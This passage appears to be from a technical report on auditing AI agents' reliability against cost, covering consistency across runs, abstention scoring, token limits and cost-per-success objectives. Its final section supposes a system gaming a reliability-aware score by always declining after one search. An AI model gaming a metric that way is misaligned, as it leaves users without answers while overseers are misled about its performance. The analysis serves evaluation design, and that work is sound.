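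Raising the temperature of Qwen3-4B from 0.05 to 0.7, which makes its choice of tokens more random, hardly changed average success, which went from 31% to 30%. But among tasks where the model placed any orders, the share of run pairs with different orders rose from 8% to 29%. At the higher temperature, the orders varied on ten tasks, and the benchmark marked every run of those tasks as a failure.

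The larger Llama-3.1-8B was even less consistent. At the higher temperature it placed orders on 43 tasks, and the orders varied between runs on all of them. On 28 of these tasks, the runs disagreed about a coded value, a dose or what to measure. On 26, some runs placed an order and others placed none. On 22 of the 43, every run received the same failing verdict even though the orders differed, so someone correcting the mistakes would have to look for different ones after each run. Both models failed more than two-thirds of the time, and larger models may behave very differently.

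Bellibatlu and colleagues also point out that the share of tasks on which at least one run differs can only rise as runs are added. The share of *pairs* of runs that differ doesn't have this bias, so it is better for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

The study also shows why an audit should check the actual records. The benchmark returns a success message to the agent whenever an order request is readable, without sending the request to the record server. Some agents sent orders to an address that the real server rejects.

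### Errors, abstentions and confidence

Measuring a rare error rate takes many tasks. If 300 different tasks produce no unnoticed error, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would give that result only 5% of the time. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, an engineer would need about 3,000 tasks with no unnoticed error.

The severity of errors matters as well as their number. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes failures of AI agents as mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues weight a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1, so one deleted database counts only as much as four minor violations. An audit should therefore also list the worst failures individually.

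Counting only correct answers treats a wrong answer the same as declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if they were confident. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort were both right on 39% of questions. Of the questions they didn't get right, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer to 64% and GPT-5 to 81%, or about 39% and 49% of all questions. If both models cost the same to run, they would tie on correct answers per dollar.

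Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of questions correctly, but it had the highest score, 4.8, because it was wrong on only about 31%. It is a better choice than Grok 4 if the harm from a wrong answer is more than roughly 0.4 times the benefit of a right one. The score weights the harm and benefit equally, which may far understate the harm of wrong answers to legal or medical questions. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth, so an audit should report abstentions separately.

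Calibration has a similar weakness. A system that always reports 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. The audit therefore also needs a measure of *discrimination*. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by taking every pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. Their Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination.

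### Token limits on reasoning models

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 kinds of simple calculation, such as sorting a list or finding a mean. They also limited some reasoning models to 1,024 tokens. The last column here is derived from their figures for the Phi family.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Correct answers per million tokens |
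|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 35.8% | 89 | 4,000 |
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 379 | 2,080 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, limited | 53.5% | 1,014 | 530 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, no such limit | 72.2% | 6,066 | 120 |

The limit more than quadrupled Phi-4-reasoning's correct answers per token but raised its error rate from 28% to 47%. An engineer who tuned this model to maximise that ratio would therefore impose the limit. Phi-4 uses fewer tokens and is more accurate than the reasoning model with or without the limit, so switching models would be a much better way to save tokens. But if Phi-3-mini is also an option, it has the highest ratio of the four, even though it gets nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong.

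Srivastava and colleagues applied the 1,024-token limit only when running the model, which had never learned to finish within it. The limited responses averaged almost 1,024 tokens, so many of the new failures were probably unfinished answers, which are easier to notice than wrong ones. DLER trained models with a length cut-off, and they kept their accuracy.

Asking Phi-4-reasoning to be concise cut its token use by 63% but also lowered its accuracy. The tasks involved only calculation, so this result doesn't show whether such requests make models state more false facts. Auditors can test this by asking a model the same factual questions with and without the request.

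Cutting reasoning effort doesn't always lower average accuracy. On these simple tasks, o3 was right 97% of the time at low, medium and high effort. But its rate of getting all eight attempts at a task right could be anywhere from 78% to 97% at each setting, so the equal averages don't show that it is as consistent at low effort as at higher effort.

Srivastava and colleagues also propose an "Overthinking Score", the harmonic mean of accuracy and token efficiency, where efficiency runs from 1 for the fewest tokens on the list to 0 for the most. Phi-4-reasoning scores 0.352 and Phi-3-mini scores 0.566. Even with a harmonic mean in place of division, a model that is usually wrong can still beat one that is usually right by using fewer tokens.

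### Repeated runs at different levels of spending

Spending more can raise average success without doing much for consistency. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, built systems of one, three, five and seven agents and gave them 89 technical tasks in a computer terminal. These are the results with GPT-5-mini:

| Agents | Average success | Share of solved tasks solved in every run |
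|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 42% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 46% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 36% |
| 7 | 31.5% | 46% |

The last column misleadingly makes the five-agent system look the least consistent. Sander and colleagues ran that system five times and the single agent three times, and solving a task in all five runs is harder than solving it in all three. The column also divides by the number of tasks solved at least once, which was 47 for the five-agent system and 38 for the single agent. The percentages work out to 17 tasks solved in all five runs by the five-agent system and 16 solved in all three by the single agent. On equal terms, the five-agent system is therefore at least as good as the single agent.

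The larger system wrote more than twice as many tokens as the single agent, so the single agent would score better on a ratio of success to tokens. Choosing the single agent would lower average success by about five points, but would perhaps lose only a few of the tasks that the larger system solves every time. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, no system solved more than two tasks in every run, and adding agents hardly changed average success.

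A tight budget reduces success more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models five times per task in each of two conditions, with much larger budgets than usual. Raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, increased success by 11.9 points on average. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points, so the lower limit there saves money with almost no loss of success.

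Some users would get smaller gains than these, because a run counted as a success if any of its submitted answers was right, even when the model received no feedback. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

McFadyen and colleagues define reliability as the share of runs that succeed on tasks a model has solved at least twice. By this measure, newer models were more reliable on five of six benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found only small improvements in reliability. This is probably partly because they designed their measures not to rise just because a model succeeds more often.

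Excluding tasks with fewer than two successes can make a worse system look more reliable. Suppose a system solves four of ten tasks in all five runs and another four in two of the five runs. Its reliability on those eight tasks is 70%. If a tighter budget reduces the harder four to one success each, those tasks drop out of the calculation and reliability rises to 100%, although total successes have fallen from 28 to 24. An audit should therefore keep every held-out task in the denominator.

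### Putting all-k success in the numerator

If the audit shows a loss of consistency, one correction is to divide all-k success by cost instead of single-attempt success. When tasks are equally hard and runs are independent, the numerator becomes sᵏ. By the rule for exponents, the ratio on the slow-start curve with steepness n is then highest at

s = 1 − 1/(k·n).

For n = 2, this gives:

| Successes required in a row, k | Success per attempt at the maximum | All-k success there | Cost per attempt |
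|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.0h |
| 2 | 75% | 56% | 1.7h |
| 4 | 87.5% | 59% | 2.6h |
| 8 | 93.75% | 60% | 3.9h |

Requiring eight successes in a row raises single-attempt success from 50% to about 94%. But the probability that all k attempts succeed barely rises at the objective's maximum, and for n = 2 it never exceeds e^(−1/2), or about 61%. A system optimised for a thousand successes in a row therefore achieves them only about 61% of the time. The objective is still a ratio, so it still trades failures for savings without accounting for how much harm the failures do.

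The correction does nothing if each task either always succeeds or always fails and extra spending only increases the number of tasks that always succeed. All-k success then equals average success for every k, and the maximum stays at 50%. The numerator should therefore be the measured all-k success rate, because raising the average to the eighth power would assume that every task is equally hard.

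### Counting nines

An engineer could instead divide the number of nines by the cost. On the slow-start curve with n = 2, this ratio is highest at about 80% success, which is better than 50% but well below the 94% from requiring eight successes in a row.

The result depends heavily on how quickly errors fall as spending rises. On the diminishing-returns curve with overhead, nines per dollar never stop rising. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives a much slower gain in nines as training computation increases. Under a published scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much computation, so an additional nine would take about 3 million times as much. At 95% success, one per cent more computation raises the number of nines by only about 0.05%, so nines per unit of computation fall as training grows. The derivation assumes that errors on individual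 tokens are independent, and it concerns a one-off training cost, which developers can spread over many attempts.

Measuring reliability in nines also involves an assumption about how much errors matter, because going from 90% to 99% counts the same as going from 99% to 99.9%. If all errors are equally bad, the first improvement is worth ten times as much, because it prevents 90 errors per thousand attempts while the second prevents nine.

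### Charging for checks and errors

A more direct correction counts the damage as part of the cost. Let m be the cost of checking one attempt and E the average loss from a failed one, which is the price of error multiplied by the share of failures that nobody notices. The full cost per success is then

(c + m + E·(1 − s))/s = (c + m + E)/s − E.

The last term is the same for every system, so it doesn't affect the choice. A loss of E on each failure therefore leads to the same choice as an overhead of E on every attempt, for any list of systems. This is why A and B swap ranks at about $0.24 whether the money is spent on checking or on repairing failures.

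The next table compares the corrections on the slow-start curve with n = 2. The last column assumes that all tasks are equally hard.

| Objective | Success per attempt | Cost per attempt | Eight in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success ÷ cost | 50% | 1.0h | 0.4% |
| Nines ÷ cost | 80% | 2.0h | 16% |
| Success ÷ full cost, m + E = 10h | 89% | 2.8h | 39% |
| All-8 success ÷ cost | 94% | 3.9h | 60% |
| Success ÷ full cost, m + E = 100h | 97% | 5.9h | 80% |
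| Lowest cost with a floor of 99% | 99% | 9.9h | 92% |

Charging for errors is the best way to correct a ratio when someone can estimate E, because spending then rises with the harm each error does. The corrected ratio still leaves out the value of a success, which net value includes.

A floor is safer when nobody can estimate the loss but the system would be unacceptable below a certain success rate. It can apply directly to all-k success. On Thinkingbox, requiring success in all 20 runs at least 40% of the time would admit Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra but exclude GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra.

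### Credit for declining to answer

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) corrected the numerator in another way. They tested 12 search systems, replacing the search results with generated documents that could be untrustworthy, irrelevant or false. In their "reliability-aware score" (RAS), "reliability" refers to the quality of the documents given to the agent. Each system ran only once per question under each condition, so the score doesn't measure consistent success across runs.

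A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Declining to answer earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of documents that are trustworthy, multiplied by the share that are relevant and the share that are factual. An agent therefore gets full credit for declining when the evidence is worthless and none when it is perfect. An agent that uses up its 100 allowed searches gets the same credit as one that declines, although the buyer has paid for the searches.

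They then divide total cost by total RAS. Cost is in units of one generated token, with an input token counting as a quarter of a unit and a search as 500. These are some of the results when one of the three qualities was at 0%, averaged over the three:

| System | Correct | RAS | Cost per correct answer | Cost per unit of RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine | 28% | 0.28 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| GPT-5-nano, low effort | 36% | 0.83 | 6,800 | 3,000 |
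| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 41% | 0.90 | 7,300 | 3,300 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 27% | 0.96 | 205,400 | 58,000 |

AutoRefine, a small model trained to search, has the lowest cost per correct answer, while GPT-5-nano has the lowest cost per unit of RAS. The RAS ranking is an improvement because GPT-5-nano gives more correct answers and often declines to answer when it has no good evidence. With perfect documents, however, declining earns no credit and the measure becomes cost per correct answer. AutoRefine then ranks above GPT-5-nano at medium effort, even though it gets 67% of answers correct and GPT-5-nano gets 83%.

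Dividing cost by RAS also lets a system score well by always declining to answer. If it declined after one search, it would earn full credit when the evidence was worthless, probably at a cost of about 1,000 units, a third of GPT-5-nano's. Requiring systems to answer, say, at least 70% of questions correctly with perfect documents would prevent this. The system that always declines would fail, as would AutoRefine. GPT-5-nano at low effort passes with 73% and still has the lowest cost per unit of RAS when the evidence is poor.
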